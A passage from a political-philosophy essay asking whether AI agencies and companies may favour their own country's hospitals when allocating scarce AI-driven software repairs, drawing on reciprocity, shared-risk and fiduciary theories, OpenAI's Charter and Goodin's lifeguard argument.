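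Similarly, an agency that uses the law to stop foreigners from using a model coerces them directly. Blake could say that the agency owes them less than it owes residents, but it does owe them a justification.

### The argument from reciprocity

Sangiovanni's own account, in *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State* (2007), bases residents' duties to one another on contribution rather than force. States provide goods that people need whatever they want to do with their lives, such as physical security and property rights that others respect. They can do so only because residents pay taxes, keep the law and take part in public life. People who benefit from these contributions owe a fair return to those who make them. Residents therefore owe one another a fair share of what they produce together, even when the police cannot enforce the law.

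One objection is that foreigners contribute too. A country that imports its medicines relies on foreign workers for something essential. Sangiovanni can reply that those workers supply a valuable good but don't sustain the state's capacity to tax, legislate and keep order, which makes all the other goods possible. Some critics accept his principle but dispute this account of the facts, since states now depend on one another for much of that capacity. Maffettone (2014), in *Reciprocity, Equality and International Justice*, also rejects the attempt to confine equality to the state. He thinks we should worry mainly about how inequality between countries affects poverty reduction and international institutions.

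Another objection is that a duty of fair return may exclude some people inside the state. *Particularizing Obligation* (Hibbert 2011) traces how accounts of fair return have tried to include people who contribute little. Someone with no job can still be said to contribute by obeying the law when she could have caused trouble. But a severely disabled person may be unable either to work or to cause trouble, and under strict reciprocity he would be owed nothing. Hospitals treat many such people, and almost everyone would be appalled if an agency ranked hospitals by how much tax their patients had paid.

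Hibbert suggests treating reciprocity as equal respect, which governs the terms on which people live together, rather than as payment for services. Reciprocity then covers the disabled person too, but it becomes harder to explain why respect should stop at the border, unless living under the same institutions matters for some further reason.

The argument from reciprocity applies well to an agency. If taxpayers paid for its engineers and its access to the model, home hospitals have a good claim to a fair share of the work, and a foreign hospital that contributed nothing can't make the same claim. The strength of the claim presumably depends on who paid. If a partner government covered a third of the cost, its people would have a claim as well.

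A company that pays taxes takes part in the same scheme of shared laws and public support. But a company with offices in San Francisco, Dublin and Tokyo pays taxes and uses courts in three countries, so it owes a fair return in each. The duty may be heavier in the country where it does most of its work, but that doesn't give the company a single home country whose people always come first.

### The argument from shared risk

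In *States of Risk*, Vernon (2007) holds that mutual risk, not mutual benefit, justifies favouring compatriots. People without a state are exposed to attack and theft. They escape some of this danger by giving a state powers that none of them could resist alone, but in doing so they expose one another to new dangers. The state may abuse them, majorities may make bad choices for everyone, and neighbours may press them to conform. Vernon cites R. J. Rummel's count, in which governments killed more than four times as many of their own people as enemy action did. Every citizen helps to keep the state going, so each is complicit in these risks and owes the others special concern.

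Vernon's later book develops the argument, which depends on a distinction that Hibbert explains between predictable and "dynamic" risks of living under a state. Constitutions and welfare states can guard against predictable risks, such as wrongful imprisonment or destitution, and any just state must do so. Dynamic risks emerge as politics and the economy change, and no constitution can provide for them in advance. Vernon thinks the dynamic risks are what bind citizens to each other in particular.

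Miller (2011), reviewing *Cosmopolitan Regard*, asks what the risks are being compared with, since a legitimate state must avert more danger than it creates. Drivers also put one another at risk, but they judge that being able to drive is worth it. If everyone comes out ahead, he asks, who owes what to whom? He allows that the argument might work for people on whom the system imposes an unavoidable net burden.

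Some hospital patients may be among these people. Suppose a government required every hospital to keep electronic records at a time when few criminals could break into them, and an AI system that finds software flaws later makes attacks easier. Large hospitals can hire security staff, but a small rural one can't, and it can't go back to paper. The law that benefits most patients may now leave this hospital's patients worse off. An agency of the same government has a reason to help them that doesn't apply to a foreign hospital that freely chose the same software. I find this the most convincing use of Vernon's argument, although it applies only to hospitals that the state has made vulnerable.

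Hibbert raises a different objection, that exposure to one kind of risk doesn't obviously require fairness in everything else a state does. For instance, it's unclear why citizens' complicity in dynamic risk should give them special duties over health care. The records example meets this objection for one danger to hospitals, because the law created that danger. But it wouldn't show that the agency must put home patients first when it uses AI to develop medicines.

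The same state can also put foreigners at risk. An agency that keeps software flaws secret for its spies leaves hospitals abroad open to attack, and patients there can't vote against the practice. According to the publisher's summary, Vernon's *Cosmopolitan Regard* argues that we have a responsibility not to increase the risks other societies face, and to help them when their own risk-taking has failed. Vernon also holds that a group may give its members special advantages only if outsiders are free to do the same. Miller objects that this condition starts out as a duty not to interfere and grows into something like equal opportunity for every country. However broad the condition should be, it would count against an agency that helped its own hospitals by weakening other countries' defences.

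Vernon accepts that his argument would fail if political societies stopped being distinctive in these ways. For an AI company, they may already not be distinctive. If a company releases a model that criminals can misuse, it puts people at risk wherever the vulnerable software is used. People who live near its data centres bear some separate risks, but those fall on a town or county rather than the whole nation.

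### What have AI companies received?

The last argument appeals to what particular companies have received from the public rather than to general theories of the state. It has a long history in the United States. In the 1950s, University of California researchers developed a mechanical tomato harvester that eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the tomato industry. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that benefited a few private interests. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach 2026) compares this with a US commission's March 2020 proposal for publicly funded AI research infrastructure. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, said this would "democratize" access to research, while critics such as Meredith Whittaker saw it as public money for the industry's own goals.

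US support has since become more direct. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large AI data centres and make federal land available for them. He also told the Commerce Department to arrange financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives. A tax law from the same month lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of research in the United States, but they must spread the cost of research abroad over fifteen years. The Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, worth up to $200 million each. The June 2026 executive order will probably bring such companies more customers.

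Not every kind of public support creates a debt. A defence contract pays for work, so once the company has done the work and been paid, neither side owes the other anything. Publicly funded research is often free for anyone to read. If using it created a debt to American taxpayers, a French or Chinese company that used the same research would owe them as much as an American company would, and American companies would owe something to the many countries whose research they have used. Grants, cheap land and tax breaks are the clearest cases of support that creates a debt, because the public gives something up for a particular company or industry.

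A standard objection to such debts is that people owe nothing for benefits they never asked for. Hibbert gives the example of a town whose loudspeakers play the local DJ's favourite music every day. The residents can't avoid hearing it, and it would be odd to charge them for it. The objection has some force when a company merely enjoys the general safety of the country where it works, but little when the company applied for a grant or lobbied for a tax break.

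### How could a company pay the debt?

A debt for a limited benefit is normally limited too. Suppose public support has been worth $300 million to an AI company. The company could repay it by fixing software for hospitals in its home country free of charge until the repairs were worth $300 million. After that, it could treat hospitals at home and abroad alike. The debt therefore can't justify a permanent rule of home priority, which would continue after the company had repaid it.

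One reply is that a $300 million grant may have made a $30 billion company possible, so the public should share in the success as an investor would. But investors agree on their share beforehand and accept the losses when a company fails. Governments can also agree on a share, as the US government did in August 2025 when it took a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel in return for grants it had promised but not yet paid. If a government hands over money without asking for a share, it is hard to see why it may claim one later just because the company did well. The company might still have reason to be grateful, but it could then largely choose what to give back.

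Paying taxes probably repays any debt for general services. A baker relies on the courts, the police and the roads, but few people think she has to serve compatriots before tourists. She has paid her taxes, as others in her position do. The same is true of an AI company that pays fair taxes, but not if it has paid very little because of deductions it lobbied for, or if the tax law requires less of rich companies than it should. A company can also hardly claim to have repaid a tax break with the taxes that the break reduced.

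A company that owes a debt still has to consider how to repay it. If a woman owes her brother $500 and meets a stranger who needs a taxi to the hospital, she should pay for the taxi and repay her brother later. In the earlier choice between two hospitals, a company that picked the smaller home hospital to repay its country would leave 2,000 more people in danger, although it could have repaid the debt with money. The debt could justify choosing the home hospital only if the company could offer nothing but repairs, or if the two hospitals were otherwise equal.

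It also matters who the creditor is. If the company owes the debt to the state, the government can decide how the company repays it. The government might ask for cash or help with military software, or cancel the debt altogether. The managers of a rural hospital would then have no complaint against the company, though they might have one against the government.

If the company owes the people who paid, its creditors are harder to find, because they include foreign residents, citizens who have since moved abroad and taxpayers who have died. Paying the treasury may be the only practical way to reach most of them. But the tomato workers were a smaller group with a stronger complaint, because their taxes helped pay for the machine that replaced them. Workers who lose their jobs to AI developed with public support could make a similar complaint, as could a town that gave up cheap power for a data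 centre. They could fairly ask for compensation even after the government considered the company's debt settled. The compensation would be owed to them because of what they paid and lost, so a prosperous hospital elsewhere in the country couldn't claim it on their behalf.

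## Does a legal mandate or a public promise settle whom the institution must serve?

Duties can also come from a statute or a public promise, but neither settles by itself whom an institution must serve. An agency's mandate usually names the people it serves. Read literally, it would have the agency repair the smaller hospital at home, but it leaves open what citizens were entitled to ask of the agency. Several AI companies have announced that they work for the benefit of humanity. That promise is vaguer than it sounds, though at face value it would have a company repair the larger hospital abroad.

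### The government as its citizens' agent

An accountant who manages a family's savings can't give the money to a malaria charity without asking, even if she believes it would do more good there, because it isn't hers. Lawyers call her a fiduciary, meaning someone who holds power over another person's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. Criddle and Fox-Decent (2016) point out in *Keeping the Promise of Public Fiduciary Theory* that jurists have described governments in similar terms for centuries. One of their examples is *Stone v. Mississippi* (1879), in which the US Supreme Court called the power of governing "a trust committed by the people to the government".

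If officials hold their powers in trust for citizens, an agency seems to have a straightforward reason to put its own country's hospitals first. Its engineers' time belongs to the citizens, and the officials agreed to use it on their behalf. This reason doesn't depend on national feeling or on how much tax each patient has paid.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan examined this argument in a 1999 article about humanitarian intervention, military action to stop atrocities in another country. He rejects the theory behind the argument, that the state is a "discretionary association for the mutual advantage of its members". According to *In Defense of Discretionary Association Theories of Political Legitimacy* (Arvan 2009), Buchanan has two versions of the theory in mind. In the simple version, a state must always act in its own citizens' best interests. An agency could repair a hospital in Accra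 only if this also helped people at home, for instance by stopping malicious software before it spread. In the democratic version, a state must do what its citizens decide democratically, so the agency could repair the hospital if voters wanted it to.

Buchanan objects that states sometimes have a duty to stop a genocide abroad, whether or not their citizens would gain from intervening or vote for it. If every government stood by whenever its neighbours massacred people, then on either version none would have acted illegitimately, provided that each served its own citizens or followed their wishes. Buchanan concludes that a state can't be merely its citizens' instrument. He thinks people have a natural duty to help bring everyone under just institutions, and that they can use their states to fulfil it.

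Dobos (2008), in *Justifying Humanitarian Intervention to the People Who Pay For It*, argues that Buchanan underestimates how strong the citizens' complaint is and overestimates how many interventions it applies to. *The Internal Legitimacy of Humanitarian Intervention*, a later chapter with the same title as Buchanan's article, accepts that a state's primary duty is to its own citizens, and argues that governments therefore need special procedures for authorising humanitarian wars.

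These wars are a hard case for anyone who thinks a state may serve foreigners, because the state's own citizens can die in them. Software repairs are much easier to justify, since an agency's citizens face only some delay if it lends three engineers to Accra for a week. But genocide is an unusually strong reason to act, so a duty to help stop one wouldn't imply a duty to repair foreign hospitals' software.

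### Duties that citizens already had

Arvan replies that Buchanan has misdescribed the theory. Buchanan names John Locke and John Rawls as its defenders, but Arvan finds that neither asks states to serve only their own citizens. In Locke's account, people have a duty, even before any state exists, to protect the rights of all humankind. These rights include a right to aid for anyone in extreme want who has no other way to survive. People set up a state because it protects their own rights better than they could separately, but doing so doesn't release them from what they already owed to everyone else.

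Arvan finds a similar structure in Rawls, which he describes by distinguishing internal from external legitimacy. A state is internally legitimate if it can justify its power to its own members, which roughly requires laws and institutions that they would agree to under fair conditions. It is externally legitimate if it can justify its power to everyone else, which roughly requires it to promote respect for basic human rights everywhere. Outsiders can therefore make some demands of a state, but its citizens can demand more.

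This describes an agency's position better than the accountant example does, and it resembles Blake's view that residents can claim a fair share but foreigners only a minimum. But an agency with too few engineers may have to choose between the two claims. Locke's condition that the needy person has no other way to survive helps a little. A French hospital could probably turn to the French government's security experts, so its claim on an American agency would be weak. A hospital whose intensive care systems were about to fail, in a country with no such experts, would have a much stronger claim.

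### States as trustees of humanity

The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti goes further and argues that governments are trustees for humanity as well as for their own people. In *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013), he compares an older idea of sovereignty to owning a large estate cut off from its neighbours by rivers or deserts. A state today, he says, is more like the owner of a small flat in a crowded tower block of two hundred families, where nobody can move out and what each family does affects the others.

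He gives three grounds for the trusteeship in his own summary of the article for *AJIL Symposium* (2013):

- People have a right to control their own lives, and they can't do so if foreign governments make decisions that shape their opportunities without hearing them.
- Governments must recognise that everyone has equal moral worth, so they owe an explanation when they treat foreigners differently.
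- The earth belongs to everyone, so a state that keeps part of it for its own use has to justify this to the rest.

The first two apply easily to AI. One government's decision about who may use a model can change what hospitals and banks in dozens of countries are able to do.

Benvenisti derives modest duties. Legislatures, ministries and courts must take foreigners' interests into account when they make and carry out policy, and must give the people affected a voice in their decisions. They must also accommodate foreign interests when the state loses nothing by doing so, and in a catastrophe they may have to accept some loss. A state has these duties even if other states don't reciprocate. Benvenisti stops at this minimum because states have no adequate system for sharing heavier burdens. He also accepts that governments may have good reasons to give their own citizens priority.

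An agency that followed these rules could repair the home hospital first, but it would have to consider the hospital in Accra and let Ghana's health ministry explain how much danger the patients there are in. Once its engineers had written a patch for the home hospital, the agency would have to share it with any foreign hospital that ran the same software. If attackers shut down hospitals across a whole country, the agency might have to send engineers as well.

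The word "costless" could mean that the third duty almost never applies. Even emailing a patch takes someone an afternoon, and a spy agency would say it loses something when a foreign hospital repairs a flaw the agency had hoped to use. The duty is more plausible if it also applies when the institution's loss is trivial next to the foreigners' gain. But it would then be a rule about how to weigh interests rather than about spare resources, and it would limit home priority more than Benvenisti's minimum does.

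Older law was less generous to outsiders. Benvenisti cites a 1905 claims commission decision that the Venezuelan government's "first duty was to itself". He thinks the law has since changed, and that some doctrines already limit states for the sake of outsiders, such as the right of ships to pass through another country's straits. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* of his EU-funded research project also concludes that existing law imposes some duties of this kind. The International Court of Justice used the phrase "trustees of humanity" in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, although it was discussing what the present generation owes to later ones. *Trustees of Humanity* (Benvenisti 2026) argues that the opinion supports his theory in several respects. An advisory opinion doesn't bind states, and none of this law was written with AI in mind, so for now these duties have more moral than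 legal force when an agency decides whom its AI system will protect.

Trusteeship has a bad history because colonial powers also claimed to govern for the good of other peoples. Benvenisti answers that his version lets foreigners take part in a powerful state's decisions but gives no state a right to interfere abroad. An agency therefore couldn't cite its duties to humanity as a reason to enter a foreign hospital's network without permission, even to repair it.

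### Power over people who are not citizens

The legal scholars Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent base a state's duties on its use of power rather than on the effects of that power. *Fiduciaries of Humanity* (2016) starts from the principle that nobody may dictate terms to an equal. Without a public authority to settle their disputes, private people would do this to one another. A state solves the problem only if it doesn't dictate terms to them itself. They argue that international law therefore authorises states to hold public power on condition that they use it on behalf of everyone subject to it, citizen or not. Fox-Decent and Criddle (2018) restate this argument in *The Internal Morality of International Law*.

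Torture and enslavement could never meet this condition, because nobody could do either to a person on that person's behalf. They are therefore wrong whatever the state hopes to gain. A health warning on cigarette packets limits the maker's freedom of expression, but a government can publicly justify the warning to everyone affected, including the maker.

The theory yields two main duties to outsiders. The first is to give terror suspects whom a state detains abroad humane treatment and due process. A state that denied them these things could not credibly claim to hold them on their own behalf as well as everyone else's, and it would undermine its authority to detain them. The second is to protect refugees. International law divides the earth's surface among states, so a person whom every state turned away would be trespassing wherever she stood. In return for their territory, states must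 therefore help protect refugees and may not send them back to danger.

This theory covers a foreign hospital only if the hospital is subject to the agency's power. A hospital that never reaches the top of the repair list isn't, just as a sick person abroad isn't subject to the power of a doctor who treats someone else. A hospital whose network the agency secretly entered would be. Someone also seems to be subject to a government's power when it forbids her to use an AI model because of her nationality, as the US government did in June 2026. The government would then owe her a fiduciary's due regard and have to be able to explain why her case differs from a citizen's.

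Benvenisti's duties cover many more people, because they extend to anyone a policy affects. His article cites a dispute over how to draw this line. Goodin would include everyone a decision might possibly affect, while the philosopher Nancy Fraser would include only those subject to the same structure of governance. For an AI system that finds flaws in software used all over the world, Goodin's test would include almost everyone alive. An agency couldn't hear them all, so in practice they would need to speak through health ministries, hospital associations and international bodies.

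### What citizens can authorise

People can't give an agent a permission they lack themselves. A man who may not burgle his neighbour's house can't make the burglary right by hiring someone to do it. Similarly, if citizens have a duty not to harm innocent foreigners, an election can't entitle their agency to disable a foreign hospital.

But citizens do seem to authorise their state to do things that none of them may do alone, such as tax their neighbours or lock up a thief for three years. Locke answers that everyone originally had a right to punish wrongdoers and handed it over to the state. Fox-Decent and Criddle answer that the state acts on behalf of everyone subject to it, including the thief. Neither answer extends to harming innocent foreigners. The patients in Accra have done nothing that would justify punishing them, and an attack on their hospital isn't done on their behalf just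 because people in Ohio voted for it.

Aid is a harder case, because citizens are often free to keep their resources. A trustee of a child's inheritance may not give it to charity, but she has to pay the child's debts out of it. Similarly, if citizens owe aid to foreigners in desperate need, an agency that provides it is meeting their obligation. If aid is generous but not owed, the agency has to wait for citizens or their representatives to approve it. So even if an agency works for its citizens, we need to know what they owe foreigners before we can work out what it should do abroad.

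Favouring compatriots may seem harmless when millions of people do it separately, but it is also harder to defend when one institution that controls a scarce AI system does it for all of them. If a woman gives her spare money to a local clinic, a foreign clinic can still ask someone else. If her government decides who may use one of the few systems that can find a dangerous flaw, those it refuses may have nobody else to ask.

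An official is in a different position from the legislature that gave her the job. If she secretly diverted to Accra the cybersecurity tools meant for American infrastructure under Executive Order 14409, she would be abusing her position, much as the accountant would by giving away the family's savings. She could still share a finished patch if her instructions allowed it, refuse to take part in an attack on a hospital, and argue for a wider mandate. The mandate largely settles how she may divide the engineers' time, but citizens and legislators are responsible for whether it was fair.

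### What AI companies have promised

OpenAI has made the strongest promise to humanity. In its 2018 Charter, which was still online in August 2026, it commits to using any influence it gains over the deployment of artificial general intelligence (AGI) "for the benefit of all" and says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first.

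Other statements of the mission have changed. The Fletcher School compared OpenAI's tax filings and found that the forms for 2022 described a mission to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", while a form filed in late 2025 gave the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the removal of "safely" had raised fears that OpenAI would put profit ahead of safety. The change from "humanity" to "all of humanity" matters more for the choice between serving compatriots and serving everyone.

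In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published five principles to guide the company's work. *Our principles* (Altman 2026) keeps the mission to benefit all of humanity and adds the hope of a future "where everyone can have an excellent life". It omits the sentence about a fiduciary duty and the pledge to stop competing. Altman also wrote that the company would have to be ready to update its positions and would be open about when and why its principles changed.

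Other companies have made broader and vaguer promises. In 2023 Anthropic described its purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Google DeepMind has described its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. In these statements, neither company says how the benefits should be divided among countries.

### Humanity and national leadership

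The same companies also speak as if the success of their home country, or of democracies, were part of their job. OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries to help governments build on what it called "democratic AI rails". A document on OpenAI's approach to security in that programme lists three principles: keeping the company's lead in technology, building an international coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", and keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America. Its public policy agenda of June 2026 includes both the mission to benefit all of humanity and support for a leading American role in setting international standards.

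Other companies have taken positions like OpenAI's. When Google revised its AI principles in February 2025, it wrote that democracies should lead AI development and dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on the company's commitment to American leadership in AI.

These statements are consistent if national leadership is a means to benefiting everyone. OpenAI presents its three principles that way, as a guide to advancing its mission around the world. A company could sincerely believe that people everywhere will be safer if the most capable systems stay in a country with courts and elections. But if moving some of its most advanced data centres to Kenya or India would do more for humanity and create no extra danger, a company that took its mission seriously would have to consider it. If it refused regardless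 of the evidence, it would be treating American leadership as a goal in itself.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, makes the order of priority less clear. It describes the development of AI from three overlapping perspectives, commercial, national and human, and says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. A reader could take the national perspective as one part of what is good for humanity, or as something to balance against it.

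Favouring democracies also differs from home priority. Ghana holds competitive elections, so favouring democracies gives a company no reason to put a hospital in Ohio ahead of one in Accra. It does give the company a reason to put both ahead of a hospital under a dictatorship, but the patients there didn't choose their government, and most can't remove it. Fear that the government would misuse a model might justify keeping the model out of the country, but not withholding a patch for the hospital's software.

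### Does a promise to humanity create a duty to each person?

If a donor promises to benefit a village and builds a school, a villager without children has no right to an equivalent gift, because the donor made the promise to the village as a whole and kept it by building the school. A promise to benefit humanity may work the same way. If so, a company could keep it by making the world richer or healthier overall, even if some people gained nothing.

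The wording "benefits all of humanity" suggests that nobody is left out, but it doesn't define what counts as a benefit. A translator who loses her job to AI and later gets a better cancer drug because of it has both lost and gained. Someone has to decide whether the promise covers each change separately or only her life as a whole, and whether to compare her life with what it would have been without AI or if another company had built it.

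Someone who is promised something can usually demand that the promise be kept or release the other person from it, but humanity as a whole can do neither. Davis's test for a duty is whether another person could hold you to it. By that test, the managers of the hospital in Accra could complain if OpenAI had promised them repairs. It is much less clear that they could complain if OpenAI had promised to benefit all of humanity and then repaired a different hospital. Nobody in Accra chose OpenAI to act for them either, and a company that decides by itself what is good for humanity has some of the faults of the older kind of trustee. Benvenisti's requirement to hear the people affected would be reasonable for companies that make such promises too.

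Even so, a company that gains staff, customers and public trust by promising to work for everyone has given all of them a reason to object if it works only for one country. Engineers may have turned down better-paid jobs because of the mission, and governments may have trusted the company with their citizens' data. They would have a stronger complaint than a hospital that never heard of the Charter, though the hospital may need the help more.

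This also affects how easily the company can change its wording. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, an essay on OpenAI's duties, opens with a vegan who lectures his friends about the harm meat does to the planet, then orders a steak and explains that saving humanity doesn't require being vegan after all. If he had only described his own plans, his friends couldn't say he had wronged them, but they could if he had raised money from them by promising never to eat meat. OpenAI's Charter is worded as a promise ("we commit"), while Altman's principles come with a warning that they may change. Someone who relied on the Charter can fairly expect more than an announcement that the company has changed its mind.

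### Does "benefit all" mean "benefit equally"?

Suppose advanced AI adds $1,000 billion a year to the world's income. The 300 million people of the home country receive $990 billion of it, or $3,300 each. The other 8 billion people share the remaining $10 billion, or $1.25 each. Everyone has benefited, so "benefits all of humanity" can't mean "benefits everyone equally".

Most people would still think that the company had broken its word. If a host promises dinner for all his guests, then serves one a roast and the others a cracker, it's no defense that they all ate. Each guest expected a dinner, even if the portions weren't equal. The Charter's promises about the benefit of all come under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", which supports a similar reading. Altman's hope that everyone can have an excellent life sets a standard far above $1.25 a year, though a company could meet it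 and still give some people more than others.

The promise of a fiduciary duty to humanity goes further. A trustee with several beneficiaries must normally be even-handed between them, although she needn't give them identical amounts. Fox-Decent and Criddle also say that public fiduciaries must treat like cases alike and show due regard for everyone's legitimate interests. If OpenAI meant "fiduciary" literally, it couldn't put a home hospital ahead of a foreign one in the same danger merely because of where it was, though it could do so for a relevant reason, such as knowing the home hospital's systems better. This promise is therefore the clearest support for impartiality in any of these documents, but Altman's newer principles leave it out.

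In a separate promise, his principles call for key decisions about AI to follow "democratic processes" and "egalitarian principles", and not to be left to AI companies alone. An American election is a democratic process, but Ghanaians, for example, cannot vote in it. If a company handed its most important decisions to the US government, the process would be democratic for Americans but hard to call egalitarian for everyone else.

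### Can a promise cancel an earlier duty?

Only the person owed a duty, or someone with authority to act for that person, can waive it. A father can't escape paying child support by promising all his money to a hospital. Similarly, if an AI company owes its home country something in return for public support, a promise to humanity doesn't cancel that duty. Nor can a contract with a government release the company from its duty not to endanger people abroad.

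Promises matter more where the company was free to choose. A shop owner who may give her unsold bread to anyone loses some of that freedom when she promises it to the shelter across town. If the earlier arguments about nationality are right, a company usually has no associative duty to put compatriots first, but it may favor them with its gifts. Once it has promised to use its influence for the benefit of all, it can no longer simply ignore the needs of foreign patients. To choose the home hospital, it would need a reason other than a preference for helping its own.

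People who deal with the company after it makes the promise also know about it. An investor who bought shares in OpenAI after reading the Charter can hardly object when the company spends money abroad. A government that offers a grant can ask the company to put the home country first as a condition, and the company can then accept, refuse or bargain.

### Who could enforce the promise?

A promise can bind morally even if no court would enforce it. OpenAI's Charter is probably an example, since a hospital in Accra would have little chance of enforcing such a general statement of purpose in court. The company's charitable purpose has more legal force. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and *An Open Letter* quotes articles of incorporation that commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The letter comes from Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring.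 The group treats the public as the beneficiary of the charitable purpose and looks to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect it.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Bret Taylor, the chair of its board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controlled the business and held shares in it worth about $130 billion. Under agreements with the two attorneys general, directors of the new corporation must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make safety and security decisions. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this the most important concession the attorneys general won.

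The rule may not cover many of the choices between people at home and people abroad. It seems to apply to decisions about whether a model is safe to release, but not obviously to the price a foreign hospital pays for it or to a programme of free repairs. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website, also objects that the people who must put the mission first are mostly the people who run the business. By its count, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the corporation's board.

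For other decisions, the corporation has the looser duties of a public benefit corporation, a legal form that Anthropic also uses. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter, but doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a foreign hospital without such a stake can't sue to enforce it.

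Two officials elected by the voters of California and Delaware are therefore mainly responsible for enforcing OpenAI's promise to humanity. They can hold OpenAI to a purpose that covers the whole world, and nothing in that purpose requires them to put their own voters first. But unlike the hospital in Accra, a hospital in Sacramento that thought OpenAI had neglected it could complain to an official who needs its patients' votes.

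## Can an impartial rule tell each institution to look after its own country first?

A hospital can treat all patients as equally important and still give each one her own doctor, because patients do better when a particular person is responsible for them. The political philosopher Robert Goodin explains duties to compatriots in the same way. His explanation depends on the arrangement being good for everyone, not on national feeling, taxes or promises.

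### How states treat foreigners better than citizens

Goodin begins with cases in which a government has to treat foreigners better than its own people. Britain may requisition a British ship in Dutch waters, but except in an extreme emergency it may not take a Dutch ship, even one in British waters. A state can conscript and tax its own citizens living abroad, but not foreigners living abroad. It can dam a river even if this harms its own farmers downstream, but not if it harms farmers across a border. In 1988, when Goodin was writing, US law limited the liability of nuclear reactor operators to $560 million. If an accident at a reactor in Detroit had spread fallout over Canada, that limit would not have applied to Canadians' claims under international law.

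A state must do more for its citizens than for foreigners, but it may also impose more on them, as in these cases. This is a problem for the view that a special relationship just strengthens the duties people already have. If it did, a state would have a stronger duty not to harm its citizens as well as a stronger duty to help them.

One explanation is that a country is a mutual-benefit society, whose members accept burdens in return for benefits. Outsiders receive none of the benefits, so the society may not make them carry the burdens. Goodin rejects this explanation because it gets the membership of real countries wrong. A mutual-benefit society would admit the many foreign workers who contribute for years without gaining the rights of citizens. It would also exclude people too disabled to contribute, as strict reciprocity would, though real countries count them as citizens from birth.

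### Lifeguards and doctors

Goodin's own explanation starts from general duties. Suppose a swimmer is drowning in front of hundreds of people, none of them much closer or stronger than the rest. If they all rush in, they will get in one another's way and several may drown. Appointing a lifeguard solves this problem by making the rescue her job in particular, though everyone on the beach shares the duty.

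He gives several reasons for dividing general duties in this way. People who specialise do better work, and nobody can keep track of the details of thousands of cases at once. Some processes, such as a criminal trial or a child's upbringing, depend on each person having someone on her side. If every doctor in a hospital with two hundred patients divided his time equally among them, all the patients would get worse care.

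On this view, borders determine which government protects each person. The American government looks after Americans and the Ghanaian government looks after Ghanaians because people everywhere are better off if each person has a government responsible for them. Duties to compatriots are real, but all of their moral force comes from general duties to everyone.

The lifeguard shouldn't leave her post whenever she thinks she could do slightly more good on another beach. Bystanders should let her work, even if one of them swims a little better. If she is bad at her job, the usual remedy is to replace her later, and only gross incompetence would justify a bystander taking over. Similarly, an agency could keep to a list of home hospitals without comparing every hospital in the world each month.

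### People without a protector

The lifeguard system fails a swimmer on a beach without a lifeguard. Goodin thinks that states may press the claims of their own citizens only on the presumption that everyone has a protector. He compares people who have none to an acutely ill patient who arrives at a hospital and, through a clerical error, isn't on any doctor's list. The doctors may not all ignore her on the grounds that she is nobody's patient. She is the "residual responsibility" of all of them. In the same way, all states share residual responsibility for refugees and anyone else whose own state can't or won't protect them.

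States hold this duty collectively, so it doesn't require any particular state to take in a particular refugee. But a state would be wrong to press its citizens' claims strongly at the expense of people who have no protector. States that want to favour their own citizens also have a duty to make sure that everyone else has a competent protector, just as bathers who want to swim undisturbed have a duty to appoint a lifeguard.

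A protector also needs the means to protect people. David Miller objected that the theory puts badly-off people in charge of other badly-off people. Goodin replies that this is a criticism of existing borders, and that his theory supports it. If a state has too few resources for the people in its care, other states should transfer resources to it or help it in some other way. He concludes that in the world as it is, giving priority to compatriots is often, perhaps usually, wrong.

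### Ten protectors or two

Suppose ten equally populous countries have a hundred hospitals each. In every country, twenty hospitals have a software flaw that could shut down intensive care, and the other eighty have a minor flaw. An institution with a suitable AI system can repair a hundred hospitals a year.

If every country has such an institution, home priority works. Each institution repairs the hundred hospitals in its own country, so all thousand are safe by the end of the year and no one wastes time comparing hospitals across borders.

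Now suppose only two countries have such an institution. If both put their own country first, they repair all two hundred hospitals at home, including 160 with minor flaws. The other eight countries get no repairs, and 160 of their hospitals still have the dangerous flaw. The rule is the same as before, but the reason for it no longer holds because most people have no capable protector.

Each institution could take charge of five countries, its own and four others, and repair the twenty dangerous flaws in each. Together they would remove all two hundred dangerous flaws in the same year, without making a fresh comparison of a thousand hospitals every month. This still divides the labour, but it gives the home country no priority, since that country is now one of five. Until somebody reassigns the other eight countries, Goodin's argument can't justify repairing minor flaws at home while dangerous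 ones remain abroad. The institutions might still begin with the dangerous flaws at home if they could reach those hospitals soonest.

### How many countries have a capable protector?

Few countries host a leading AI developer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom, though the list is hand-picked. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, written when OpenAI's GPT-5 was the leading model, found that only seven countries had a model in the world's top 200. Of the seven, Israel was furthest behind the United States, at 11 months. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports a later update, in which China was 5.3 months behind and South Korea 5.9.

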